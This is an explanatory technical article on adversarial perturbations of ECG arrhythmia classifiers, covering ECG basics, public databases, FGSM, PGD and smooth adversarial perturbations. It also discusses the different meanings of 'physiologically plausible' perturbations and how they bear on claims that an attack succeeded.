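# Physiologically plausible adversarial perturbations of ECG arrhythmia classifiers

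## ECGs, arrhythmia classifiers and adversarial examples

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as voltage over time. Doctors use ECGs to diagnose arrhythmias, which are disturbances of the heart's rate or rhythm, and neural networks now read some ECGs for them. An adversarial perturbation is a signal added to an ECG to make such a network give a wrong answer. The standard methods for computing these perturbations come from research on images, and on an ECG they leave jagged marks that no heart produces. Researchers have therefore looked for perturbations that are "physiologically plausible", meaning roughly that the altered trace could still pass for a patient's recording. They have used the phrase in several senses, so judging an attack requires knowing which one its designers meant.

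### Waves, leads and samples

A heartbeat normally begins in the sinus node, a small patch of tissue in the right atrium. An electrical discharge (depolarization) spreads across the two upper chambers, the atria, producing the P wave on the ECG, and then across the two lower chambers, the ventricles, producing the QRS complex. The T wave appears as the ventricles recover (repolarization). The ST segment is the nearly flat stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave. Cardiologists watch it closely because a raised or lowered ST segment can indicate a heart attack or poor blood supply to the heart.

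Clinical sources often give wave heights in millimetres of ECG paper, at 0.1 millivolts (mV) per millimetre. The normal P wave is 0.05 to 0.25 mV high and lasts 0.06 to 0.12 seconds in Practical Clinical Skills' *ECG Basics EKG Module*. The QRS complex is the tallest part of the trace. It lasts 0.06 to 0.10 seconds, according to Western Carolina University, and its height ranges from 0.1 or 0.2 mV to 1.5 mV or more, depending on the person and the lead. Queen's University's *Normal ECG* puts the upper limit of normal at 2.5 to 3.0 mV. In the same guide, a normal ST segment, which lasts about 0.08 seconds, can sit up to 0.2 mV above the baseline in some chest leads but never more than 0.05 mV below it. The T wave is broad and rounded, usually a few tenths of a millivolt high, and lasts 0.10 to 0.25 seconds in Carepatron's *Normal ECG Values Chart*. A change of 0.05 mV is therefore small relative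 to a QRS complex of 1.5 mV, but as large as the smallest normal P wave.

A lead is one voltage trace, measured between particular electrodes or combinations of them. Handheld and wrist-worn devices record a single lead. *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording* (Clifford, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes the AliveCor device, which records an equivalent of lead I while the user holds one electrode in each hand. A hospital ECG has 12 leads from ten electrodes, with six limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) and six chest leads (V1 to V6). The limb leads are different combinations of the same few electrodes, so at every instant lead II equals lead I plus lead III, and aVR, aVL and aVF add up to zero. In *A 12-lead electrocardiogram database for arrhythmia research covering more than 10,000 patients*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used both rules to screen their recordings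 for errors.

A digital ECG is a list of voltages measured at evenly spaced instants, and the sampling rate is the number of measurements per second. At 300 Hz, a 30-second single-lead strip has 9,000 samples, and a QRS complex lasting 0.10 seconds covers 30 of them. At 500 Hz, a ten-second 12-lead ECG has 60,000 samples. Zheng and colleagues place the normal ECG between 0.5 and 50 Hz, but sampling at 500 Hz can capture oscillations of up to 250 Hz. An algorithm that alters individual samples can therefore add oscillations much faster than the waves a cardiologist reads.

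### How a reader recognises a rhythm

In sinus rhythm, the sinus node sets the heart rate. Empendium's *Standard Electrocardiography* lists a P wave before each QRS complex, upright in leads I and II, as a feature of sinus rhythm. The beats should also be evenly spaced, at 60 to 100 a minute, the normal range given in the University of Arkansas' *How to Interpret 12-Lead EKGs*. The PR interval, measured from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, is normally 0.12 to 0.20 seconds.

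Atrial fibrillation (AF) is the most common sustained arrhythmia. The atria discharge without coordination, so the P waves disappear, and fine, irregular fibrillatory waves ("f waves") may appear between one T wave and the next QRS complex. The ventricles beat irregularly, which shows on the ECG as uneven RR intervals, the times between the tall R peaks of successive QRS complexes. Clifford and colleagues point out that R peaks are easy to find even in a noisy recording, while P waves and f waves are not. They also warn that many other rhythms have irregular RR intervals, so this irregularity alone is not enough to diagnose AF.

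A ventricular premature beat (or premature ventricular contraction, PVC) is a single early beat that starts in the ventricles instead of the sinus node. It has no P wave of its own before it. The discharge spreads slowly through the muscle, so the QRS complex is wide, typically 0.12 seconds or more, and differs in shape from those of neighbouring beats. The T wave usually points the opposite way to the QRS complex, and a pause often follows.

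Small perturbations affect some of these signs more than others. A change of 0.05 mV does not move the R peaks, so the RR intervals stay the same, and it will not turn a narrow QRS complex into a wide one. But it could hide a very small P wave or add a ripple to a flat baseline.

### What a classifier takes in and puts out

An arrhythmia classifier takes in the list of voltages, with one row per lead, and outputs a score for each diagnosis. In the simplest design, the scores are probabilities that sum to one, and the classifier chooses the most probable class. Other classifiers are multi-label, because a patient can have more than one condition. *Classification of 12-lead ECGs* (Perez Alday, Gu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to AF and 0.6 to first-degree atrioventricular block (a long PR interval), marks both as present, and marks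 seven other conditions, all at 0.35 or less, as absent. An attack on such a classifier might add a false diagnosis or remove a true one, so its success rate is meaningful only if the study defines which changes count as fooling the classifier.

Some classifiers label single beats. Software finds the R peaks, cuts out a short window around each one and passes it to the network. The usual source of data is the *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database* (Moody and Mark, 2005), a set of 48 half-hour recordings with about 110,000 beat labels. Researchers commonly sort the beats into five groups: beats from the sinus node, premature or other ectopic beats from above the ventricles, ectopic beats from the ventricles, fusions of a normal and a ventricular beat, and unknown. About nine beats in ten fall in the first group.

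Other classifiers assign one or more labels to a whole strip, so the data must be labeled by strip too. In the database of Zheng and colleagues, physicians attached labels such as PVC to the entire ten-second recording rather than to the abnormal beat.

An attacker faces different constraints in the two tasks. A window around one beat contains perhaps a second of signal to alter and shows little or nothing of the rhythm, so the uneven beat spacing of AF isn't visible. Success rates are also measured over different units, beats or strips. A ten-second strip contains ten or more beats, and all the beats in the MIT-BIH database come from only 47 people.

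These networks often perform well on unaltered ECGs. In *BenchECG and xECG*, Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues (2025) compared several ECG foundation models, which are trained on large ECG collections and then adapted to a particular task. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random recording with a condition above a random one without it. The adapted models reached 0.923 to 0.931 on the PTB-XL database and 0.958 to 0.981 on CPSC2018. Labelling beats in MIT-BIH was harder. The paper's new model beat earlier methods there with an F1 score of 0.677, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Most networks in the attack literature are older and smaller. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) attacked a 13-layer convolutional network with an average accuracy of 0.88. About one in eight of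 its answers was wrong before any attack, so a fair count of successful attacks excludes those ECGs.

### The public databases

Most of the data in these experiments comes from five public databases. PTB-XL, described in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2022), differs from the other four in scope. It has rhythm labels, but its five broad diagnostic classes include myocardial infarction (heart attack) and hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle), which are not arrhythmias and which ECG readers recognise by the shape and height of the waves. A successful attack on those classes is not necessarily evidence that rhythm classifiers are vulnerable.

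| Database | Size | Leads | Sampling rate | Labels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet/CinC 2017 | 8,528 public recordings, 9–61 s | 1 | 300 Hz | Four per-recording classes: normal, AF, other rhythm, too noisy | Clifford and colleagues |
| MIT-BIH Arrhythmia | 48 recordings of about 30 min, 47 people | 2 | 360 Hz | Type of each beat; also rhythm | Moody and Mark |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 recordings of 10 s, 18,869 patients | 12 | 500 Hz, with a 100 Hz copy | 71 statements; five broad classes: normal, infarction, ST/T change, conduction disturbance, hypertrophy | Wagner and colleagues |
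| CPSC2018 | 6,877 public recordings, mostly 6–60 s | 12 | 500 Hz | Nine classes: normal, AF, first-degree block, left and right bundle branch block, atrial and ventricular premature beats, ST depression, ST elevation | Perez Alday and colleagues |
| Chapman-Shaoxing | 10,646 recordings of 10 s, one per patient | 12 | 500 Hz | 11 rhythms; other conditions separately | Zheng and colleagues |

CinC stands for Computing in Cardiology, the conference that ran the 2017 contest with the data archive PhysioNet, and CPSC stands for the China Physiological Signal Challenge. The survey *Deep learning for ECG Arrhythmia detection and classification* counts 476 recordings with two or three labels in CPSC2018. Papers report different sizes for PTB-XL and Chapman-Shaoxing. Older work on PTB-XL reports 21,837 recordings, a count from before the curators removed 38 duplicates. In *A large scale 12-lead electrocardiogram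 database for arrhythmia study*, Zheng, Guo and Chu (2022) released an enlarged Chapman-Shaoxing collection with 45,152 patients.

### Adversarial examples and kinds of attack

An altered ECG, x + δ, where x is the original ECG and δ is the perturbation, is an adversarial example if someone chose δ deliberately and the classifier now makes an error. Han and colleagues also require that the perturbation leave the true label unchanged and that the result still look like a real input. Without a condition like these, the definition would be trivial to satisfy, since anyone can make a classifier report AF by giving it an ECG of AF.

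An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the particular answer the attacker chose. Han and colleagues used both, steering AF recordings towards "normal" and the other recordings towards any wrong class. In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied only targeted attacks, which they regard as more powerful.

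Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the classifier. With white-box access, they know the network's structure and weights and can calculate how its output changes with each sample of the input. With black-box access, they can at most submit ECGs and see the classifier's answers. A common approach is then to train a substitute network on those answers, attack the substitute, and hope that the same perturbation works on the original. Chen and colleagues chose the white-box setting because it gives an upper bound on what an adversary could do, and their results are best read as one.

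Attackers also differ in their access to the ECG. Someone who can edit a stored file can fit δ to that recording, but an attacker disturbing a recording in progress does not know the trace in advance and would want a universal perturbation, a fixed signal that fools the classifier on many different ECGs.

### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes a perturbation in a single step:

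$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Here f is the classifier, f(x) its output for the ECG x, and y the correct label. L is the loss, which training reduces; it is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per sample, the rate at which the loss changes with the voltage at that sample. The sign function replaces each entry with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative, and 0 if it is zero. The amplitude bound ε is the largest change allowed at any sample.

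The crude FGSM rule works because it changes every sample in the direction that raises the loss. If gⱼ is the gradient of the loss at sample j and δⱼ is the change to that sample, small changes raise the loss by about the sum of gⱼδⱼ over all samples. When no δⱼ may exceed ε in size, this sum is largest if each δⱼ equals ε with the same sign as gⱼ, which is the FGSM step. The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Each sample contributes very little, but a 30-second strip has 9,000 samples, so the total can be large.

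That calculation treats the loss as a straight line, which it is only close to x. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. It starts from x′₀ = x and repeats

$$x'_k = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x'_{k-1} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x'_{k-1}), y)\big)\big\}$$

for k = 1 to T. The step size is α, the number of steps is T, and x′ₖ is the altered ECG after step k. Clip is the projection in the method's name: wherever a sample has strayed more than ε from its original value, Clip moves it back to the limit. In one run Han and colleagues set ε = 10, α = 1 and T = 20. Twenty steps of 1 could carry a sample 20 units away, so the clipping at 10 has real work to do. For a targeted attack, the chosen wrong label replaces y and a minus sign replaces the plus, so that the steps lower the loss for the wrong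 answer.

A value such as ε = 10 cannot be interpreted without its unit. CPSC2018 files store 1,000 units per millivolt, so 10 of those units would be 0.01 mV, a fifth of the amplitude of the smallest normal P wave. Many classifiers rescale their input first, and ε may then be expressed as a fraction of the recording's standard deviation.

Chen and colleagues search for the ECG closest to the original that makes the classifier give a chosen answer, whereas PGD limits the size of the change and maximises the loss. The result depends on how closeness is measured. PGD's amplitude bound is a poor measure for an ECG trace because it limits each sample without regard to its neighbours. One sample can rise by ε and the next fall by ε, which produces the square-wave artefacts that Han and colleagues set out to remove.

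### Why anyone would alter an ECG

The most frequently suggested motive is money. Chen and colleagues imagine a cardiologist who alters patients' ECGs to get past an insurer's automatic checks, and they cite a cardiologist's conviction for billing fraud as evidence that the temptation exists. They also describe a hacker who intercepts recordings sent from a home monitor to a cloud service. Han and colleagues add that attackers could bias clinical trials or target devices that act on the ECG, such as pacemakers and defibrillators. These attack scenarios are hypothetical. If such an attack succeeded, a patient whose AF was classified as normal might go without treatment that lowers the risk of stroke, and a healthy person wrongly classified as having an arrhythmia might get unnecessary treatment.

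Someone trying to cheat an insurer could submit another patient's ECG instead of perturbing the real one. Chen and colleagues argue that the insurer could catch this swap by comparing the recording with the patient's earlier ones, because ECGs are nearly as individual as fingerprints. A small perturbation leaves that individual pattern mostly intact. The argument depends on the insurer having earlier recordings and checking them. If it doesn't, swapping the ECG is much easier than perturbing it.

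The same calculations are useful even when no attacker is expected. Accuracy on ordinary test recordings is an average, whereas PGD searches for the worst case among small changes to one recording. If a tiny change reverses the classifier's answer but not a cardiologist's reading, the network must be relying on something other than what the cardiologist reads. Han and colleagues suggest that people are steadier because they rely on coarse features, such as the RR interval and the shape of the P wave, which small perturbations barely affect. However, a hospital cannot use a failure under PGD to estimate how often the classifier will fail on its own patients. Natural variation in ECGs is not optimised to fool the classifier, and if no patient or recorder could produce the altered trace, the failure may never occur in practice.

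## What "physiologically plausible" can mean

Researchers have called altered ECGs physiologically plausible for different reasons. Han and colleagues meant a trace without the square waves that PGD produces, and *CPR* (2025), a paper on defending ECG classifiers, calls the smooth perturbations "biologically plausible waveforms". In *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses ECGs and reconstructs them, and expected its output to stay plausible because it had learned from real recordings. In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) consider a perturbation plausible if it resembles the signs of disease.

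"Physiologically plausible" can mean that a perturbation is imperceptible, natural-looking, label-preserving or physically possible. The easiest way to distinguish these requirements is to consider how someone would test each one.

### Four questions

A perturbation is imperceptible if a reader who sees the original and altered traces side by side cannot tell which is altered. Han and colleagues tested this with two clinical specialists, who on average identified the altered trace in 95% of pairs after PGD and 62% after smoothing, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a stricter standard, under which a person must not be able to detect any change. A pair of traces that visibly differ but both look genuine would meet the first standard but not the second.

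An altered ECG is natural-looking if a reader who sees only that trace takes it for a genuine recording. *PPGFlowECG* (2025) tested this with synthetic ECGs generated from a pulse signal measured optically at the skin. Five cardiologists classified 50 real and 50 synthetic traces, and most did about as well as chance, though one classified 65% correctly.

A perturbation is label-preserving if a competent reader gives the altered trace the same diagnosis as the original. The cleanest way to test this is to shuffle original and altered traces and have readers diagnose each one, as Chen and colleagues did with three cardiologists. Han and colleagues showed specialists the two traces together and asked whether they belonged to the same class. The specialists said yes for 98.6% of pairs, although seeing the traces together may encourage that answer. The same specialists did somewhat better than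 chance at spotting the smoothed perturbations, so a change can be partly visible without altering the diagnosis.

An altered ECG is physically possible if a heart, electrodes and a recorder could have produced it. The voltages need not all come from the heart, since muscle tremor and loose electrodes also affect real ECGs. Measurements and calculations can test physical possibility better than a person reading the trace can. For example, software can check whether the trace contains frequencies that the recorder's filters would have removed, or whether the leads are consistent with one another. A trace that fails such a check did not come straight from that recorder, but one that passes may still be impossible for another reason.

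### Cases that separate the requirements

Suppose a perturbation alternately raises and lowers successive samples by 0.01 mV along the whole trace. On standard ECG paper, the zigzag is a fifth of a millimetre tall, and a reader may well miss it. When the trace is magnified on a screen, the zigzag appears as a regular sawtooth that no heart produces. Jia and Liao argue that clinicians recognise this kind of high-frequency noise as a technical artefact and dismiss it.

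A constant offset has the opposite properties. Adding 0.3 mV to every sample moves the whole trace up by 3 mm, which anyone comparing it with the original will see. But the waves keep their heights above the baseline and the beats keep their spacing, so the diagnosis stays the same. The offset scores zero, the best possible, on Chen and colleagues' smoothness measure. It would have no effect on a classifier that first subtracts the average voltage.

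Gilmer and colleagues give an example from outside medicine in which obvious changes fool the software. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or re-film a television screen to get past automatic copyright checks. Viewers notice the changes but can still follow the fight.

Another patient's genuine ECG looks natural and is physically possible, because a heart produced it, but it may carry a different diagnosis. A reader who sees it next to the original will notice that the two differ but may be unable to tell which is the substitute. The swap can therefore count as imperceptible if the test is whether readers can identify the altered trace, but not under the stricter test of whether they can see any difference.

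Synthetic ECGs can have the same defect. Bao, Kamavuako and Chatterjee (2026), in *Generative Modeling for Physiological Signals*, warn that a generated ECG can appear rhythmic while its intervals or beat shapes are wrong, and treat physiological validity as a separate level of evaluation. *DiffuSETS* (2025) illustrates this in a system that generates 12-lead ECGs from written reports. Cardiologists labelled real and generated traces as machine-made about equally often, but when experts checked generated ECGs against the reports, only 76% matched every description. Some real ECGs would probably fail this test too, because readers disagree. Still, the generated traces passed for real much more reliably than they showed the requested condition.

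A 12-lead ECG can also look right in every lead and be impossible as a whole. In a robustness test in *TRACE* (2026), researchers added the same slow drift, at 0.2 Hz, to all twelve leads to imitate breathing. Each lead then shows ordinary baseline wander, but adding the same voltage to leads I, II and III breaks the rule that II equals I plus III. (The researchers had already rescaled each lead separately, which generally breaks the rule as well.) Some ECG generators are designed to keep the limb leads consistent. *SE-Diff* (2025) penalises limb leads that contradict one another, and the system in *Diffusion-based Conditional ECG Generation with Structured State Space Models* (2023) generates only two of the six limb leads and calculates the rest.

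### From a changed answer to a wrong answer

When researchers report that an attack fooled a classifier, they rely on an argument with three premises:

1. The label on the original ECG was right, and the classifier agreed with it.
2. The perturbation did not alter the correct diagnosis.
3. The classifier gave a different answer to the altered ECG.

The classifier therefore misclassified the altered ECG. If any premise is false, its output may have changed without being wrong.

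Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, state the argument in symbols. Let h(x) be the classifier's answer for an ECG x, and c(x) the correct answer. The classifier errs on the altered ECG x + δ if h(x + δ) ≠ c(x + δ). Diochnos and colleagues found that researchers were also using two other definitions of a successful attack. The first, h(x + δ) ≠ c(x), compares the new answer with the original's correct label, so it establishes an error only if c(x + δ) = c(x), a condition they call "truth proximity". The second, h(x + δ) ≠ h(x), requires only that the answer changed. It establishes an error only if truth proximity holds and the classifier was right about the original ECG. If the classifier was wrong, the perturbation might have corrected its mistake.

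Researchers could avoid these assumptions by finding c(x + δ) for each altered ECG, but perturbed inputs usually have no labels of their own (*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, 2019). A cardiologist would have to read thousands of altered traces to label them, so researchers reuse the label of the original ECG.

Even the original labels are somewhat uncertain. In Chen and colleagues' study, one of the three cardiologists disagreed with the database on one of 12 unaltered ECGs, reading AF as another rhythm. Such errors affect every accuracy figure for ECG classifiers, with or without an attack. A change in the classifier's answer is easy to observe, but the weak point in a claimed attack is usually the assumption that the correct diagnosis stayed the same. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, for example, includes this assumption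 in its definition of adversarial attacks as small perturbations "that do not change the semantic content", but each perturbation still needs to be checked against that definition.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed how badly the assumption can fail. They allowed each pixel in images of handwritten digits to change by up to 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. When people altered the images by hand within this limit, human labellers read a different digit in 88% of cases. One classifier had a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy under changes of that size. It agreed with the labellers on only 12% of the handmade examples, because it kept its old answer after the digit had changed.

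A better measure of distance will not fully solve this. An ideal measure would place every ECG closer to all ECGs with the same diagnosis than to any ECG with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because a computer could use it to diagnose a new ECG by copying the label of the nearest labelled example.

The proof rules out a perfect measure, but a cautious limit is still possible, and how safe it is depends on the diagnosis. A change of 0.01 mV cannot even out the irregular beats of AF or add a normal P wave. ST elevation is a harder case because its definition has a sharp threshold. In *Machine learning-based prediction of acute coronary syndrome*, physicians counted an ST segment as elevated at 1 mm (0.1 mV) in two neighbouring leads, with higher thresholds in V2 and V3. If two neighbouring leads both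 show 0.095 mV of elevation, adding 0.01 mV takes them over the threshold and changes the correct reading under the rule, although nobody would see a change of a tenth of a millimetre.

Larger changes make the premise more doubtful. Jia and Liao allow changes of up to 0.1 or 0.2 mV, depending on the lead, and their perturbation imitates ST elevation. A classifier that labels the altered trace "infarction", as happened in 90.2% of their successful attacks, may be correct.

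Therefore, only label preservation supports the premise directly. Strict imperceptibility gives it some support, because a reader who sees no difference has no reason to change the diagnosis. A natural look and physical possibility do not support it.

An insurer who has only the altered ECG file cannot compare it with the original, so an attacker needs the trace to look natural but does not need the change to be imperceptible. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a realistic attack that required the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original and found no compelling example. If only software checks the file, the trace may not even need to look natural, although checking whether the leads agree with each other could still expose the tampering.

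### What the trace shows and what the patient has

The "correct diagnosis" in this argument can mean the best reading of the trace or the true condition of the patient. These usually agree, but artefacts can make them differ. *Tremor Artifact Presenting as Pseudo-Ventricular Tachycardia* (Ul Haiy, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes a 47-year-old woman whose hospital monitor appeared to show ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, at up to 240 beats a minute. The pattern looked similar in all leads. A rapid-response team found her alert, with a pulse of 93, and an ECG taken afterwards showed sinus rhythm. Her tremor had produced the waves. On close review, doctors could see normal QRS complexes among the waves, so in this case a careful enough reading of the trace agreed with the patient's condition.

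Similarly, *Global Pseudo-Atrial Flutter on Electrocardiogram and the Importance of Clinical Correlation* (Jagadish and Hiremagalur, 2023) describes a 73-year-old woman whose ECG machine reported atrial flutter until someone held her trembling arms still. *Two Cases of Intraoperative ECG Artifact Mimicking Ventricular Tachycardia* (DeLeon, Weeks and colleagues, 2023) notes that even electrophysiologists, the cardiologists who specialise in heart rhythm, have misread artefacts. All these traces were physically possible and came from real patients, yet they suggested the wrong diagnosis.

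The choice of standard determines how much a successful attack proves. Editing a file does not change the patient's heart, so if "correct" means correct about the patient, every perturbation preserves the correct diagnosis, even one that replaces the whole recording with a flat line. The classifier's answer would then be wrong about the patient, but no cardiologist could do better from the same file. This standard suits questions about harm, such as whether a patient with AF goes untreated. Showing that the classifier has a weakness that human readers lack requires the other standard, and therefore a human reader who has examined the altered trace.

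For arrhythmias, the trace is usually the best evidence about the patient. The American Heart Association's statement *Standardization of electrocardiogram* (2007) calls the ECG the most accurate means of diagnosing them. Still, some rhythms need stronger evidence. *Automated differentiation of wide QRS complex tachycardia using QRS complex polarity* uses data from 421 Mayo Clinic patients with fast, wide-QRS rhythms, which can arise in the ventricles or above them. Recordings from inside the heart or an electrophysiology procedure supported the diagnosis for 192 of these patients, while the other 229 diagnoses had no such support.

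Other labels mix the two standards. PTB-XL includes the statement "voltage criteria (QRS) for left ventricular hypertrophy", which Wagner and colleagues list as a description of the waveform. A tall QRS complex can meet those criteria whether or not the heart muscle is thick.

Yang and colleagues' label describes only the patient, not the ECG trace. Their classifier predicts whether a child's left ventricle pumps out 40% or less of its blood with each beat, which doctors measure by ultrasound. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases*, the most consistent evidence for AI-read ECGs concerns tasks like this. Cardiologists do not usually read this percentage off an ECG, so a reader study cannot easily establish whether a perturbation has preserved the evidence for it.

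Yang and colleagues use cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two signals match in shape, as a stand-in for physiological plausibility. It ignores overall size, so doubling every voltage leaves the similarity at its maximum of 1, although the taller QRS complexes might now meet the voltage criteria for hypertrophy. As printed, their formula subtracts the similarity from the quantity the attack maximises, which would favour dissimilar signals. They presumably meant to subtract a distance.

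The table lists the constraints that researchers use in pursuit of each requirement.

| Requirement | Constraints that try to secure it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Imperceptible | Amplitude bound ε; a limit on the sum of squared changes | Small changes can be jagged, and magnification can reveal them |
| Natural-looking | Smoothing, as in SAP; a penalty on abrupt changes; frequency limits; an autoencoder trained on real ECGs | The trace can look genuine and carry a different diagnosis |
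| Label-preserving | Usually none of its own; a small ε or a similarity score stands in | A small change can cross a diagnostic threshold; testing the requirement takes a blind reading |
| Physically possible | Frequency limits matched to the recorder; agreement between leads; equations that simulate a heartbeat | A trace can pass every check and still be one that no heart would produce |

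## Limits on the size, smoothness and shape of a perturbation

Most attacks on ECG classifiers start with an amplitude bound ε, the largest change allowed at any sample. The bound is easy to enforce, and a small enough ε makes any perturbation hard to see. But the perturbation can still take any shape between −ε and +ε, and PGD tends to produce shapes that look nothing like a heartbeat, so researchers have added limits on smoothness and shape.

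### Why PGD draws square waves

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so each step moves a sample that strongly affects the classifier's output as far as one that barely affects it. In the 20-step run by Han and colleagues, a sample whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit, ε = 10, after ten steps, and clipping holds it there for the remaining ten. A sample's perturbation can end below the limit in magnitude only if its gradient changes sign or is exactly zero during the run.

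Most of the perturbation can therefore end up at either +10 or −10. It stays flat at one limit while neighbouring samples share a sign, and jumps by 20 from one sample to the next when the sign switches. This adds an irregular square wave to the ECG, and Han and colleagues expected a physician to recognise that such a trace is not a real ECG.

### What ε = 10 means in millivolts

Han and colleagues give no unit for ε = 10. Their recordings come from the PhysioNet/CinC 2017 database, and a file header published by Clifford and colleagues lists 1,000 stored units per millivolt. Ten units are therefore 10 microvolts (µV), or 0.01 mV.

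The conversion is right only if the network received the stored values, which is not certain. Han and colleagues took their 13-layer network from *Towards Understanding ECG Rhythm Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks and Attention Mappings* (Goodfellow, Goodwin and colleagues, 2018). Goodfellow and colleagues filtered the recordings to between 3 and 45 Hz before the network received them, and divided each one by the height of its median R peak, so that a typical R peak had a height of 1. On that scale, ε = 10 would allow changes ten times as tall as the R peak. Clinicians had trouble spotting the smoothed perturbations, so Han and colleagues can't have used that scale.

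Han and colleagues included the "too noisy" class, which Goodfellow and colleagues left out, so they must have changed the original set-up in at least one other way. The simplest explanation is that the bound is in the units in which the signals are stored, which would make it 10 µV. Jia and Liao also take it to be 10 µV. It is still possible that the signals were rescaled in some other way, in which case the perturbations were larger or smaller than that.

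Even with a bound of 10 µV, such square waves are noticeable because their edges are steep. At 300 Hz, neighbouring samples are 3.3 milliseconds apart, so a jump from −10 to +10 µV has a slope of 6 mV per second. This is three times the slope of a P wave that rises by 0.1 mV over 0.05 seconds, and many of the edges fall on stretches of baseline that should be nearly flat. The same edges would be hard to find within a QRS complex, which can rise by a millivolt in a few hundredths of a second. The amplitude bound does not account for this difference because it is the same at every point of the trace.

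### Smooth adversarial perturbations

Han and colleagues' solution, the smooth adversarial perturbation (SAP), replaces each sample of a raw perturbation with a weighted average of that sample and its neighbours. The weights come from a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped list of numbers. For a window of 2K + 1 samples, the weight at position m is

$$v[m] = \frac{\exp\left(-(m-K-1)^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{2K+1}\exp\left(-(i-K-1)^2/2\sigma^2\right)}$$

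The middle sample, at m = K + 1, has the largest weight. The width σ determines how quickly the weights fall off towards the edges. When σ is close to zero, the middle sample gets all the weight and nothing changes. When σ is very large, the result is a plain average of the window.

SAP uses five kernels and takes the mean of their results. If θ is the raw perturbation, G(s, σ) a kernel with a window of s samples, and ⊛ the operation of sliding the kernel along the signal and averaging (convolution), the altered ECG is

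$$x_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = x + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\theta \circledast G(s_i,\sigma_i)$$

The windows are 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 samples long, with widths of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 respectively. At 300 Hz, the longest window covers about 63 milliseconds, which is shorter than most QRS complexes. The smoothing therefore removes detail much finer than a heartbeat's waves but allows bumps about as broad as those waves.

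The attack then runs PGD on θ instead of on the ECG:

$$\theta_k = \operatorname{Clip}_{0,\epsilon}\big\{\theta_{k-1} + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\theta L(f(x_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{k-1})),y)\big)\big\}$$

Clipping now keeps every sample of θ between −ε and +ε. Han and colleagues initialized θ with the result of an ordinary 20-step PGD attack and ran another 40 steps, again with ε = 10 and α = 1.

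SAP measures the loss after smoothing the perturbation. If an attacker ran ordinary PGD and smoothed the result afterwards, the smoothing could remove the fast oscillations that had fooled the classifier. Because SAP's kernels are symmetric, the gradient with respect to θ is the gradient with respect to the ECG, smoothed by the same kernels. If the gradient with respect to the ECG flips sign from one sample to the next, neighbouring values largely cancel. The attack raises a sample of θ only if raising the ECG at that sample and its neighbours together would increase the loss. θ may still look like a square wave, but only its smoothed version is added to the ECG.

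Smoothing also preserves the amplitude bound. The weights wₘ of the combined kernel are positive and sum to one, so for every sample j

$$|\delta_j| = \Big|\sum_m w_m\,\theta_{j-m}\Big| \le \sum_m w_m\,|\theta_{j-m}| \le \epsilon\sum_m w_m = \epsilon$$

An average of numbers between −10 and +10 is also between −10 and +10, so an attack without smoothing can produce any perturbation that SAP can. At the same ε, the best possible smooth attack can therefore at most equal the best possible unsmoothed one.

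A worked example shows what the smoothing removes. The 5-sample kernel with σ = 1 has weights of about 0.054, 0.244, 0.403, 0.244 and 0.054. Suppose θ alternates between +10 and −10. At a sample where θ is +10, its two neighbours are −10 and the next two are +10, so the smoothed value is

$$10\times(0.403 - 2\times 0.244 + 2\times 0.054) \approx 0.23$$

The zigzag has lost almost 98% of its height. A slow wave is nearly unchanged because the samples in each window are almost equal. The table gives the remaining height of waves that start at ±10 µV and are sampled at 300 Hz.

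| Frequency of the wave | After the 5-sample kernel | After the 19-sample kernel | After averaging all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 10.0 µV | 9.9 µV | 10.0 µV |
| 5 Hz | 9.9 µV | 8.6 µV | 9.4 µV |
| 15 Hz | 9.6 µV | 1.4 µV | 5.9 µV |
| 50 Hz | 5.9 µV | 0.3 µV | 1.1 µV |
| 150 Hz (alternating samples) | 0.23 µV | 0.4 µV | 0.4 µV |

SAP limits the slope of a perturbation but has no sharp frequency limit. With these five kernels, neighbouring samples of the smoothed perturbation can differ by at most about 3.3 µV, compared with 20 µV under PGD. The 3.3 µV limit corresponds to a slope of about 1 mV per second, half that of the P wave in the earlier example. More than half of a 15 Hz wave remains after smoothing because the short kernels hardly affect it, and the lowest frequencies pass freely.

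### How often SAP worked

Han and colleagues attacked a test set of about 850 ECGs, a tenth of the 8,528 public recordings. The network originally classified about 750 of them correctly, an accuracy of 0.88. SAP changed the network's classification for 74% of those 750, or roughly 550.
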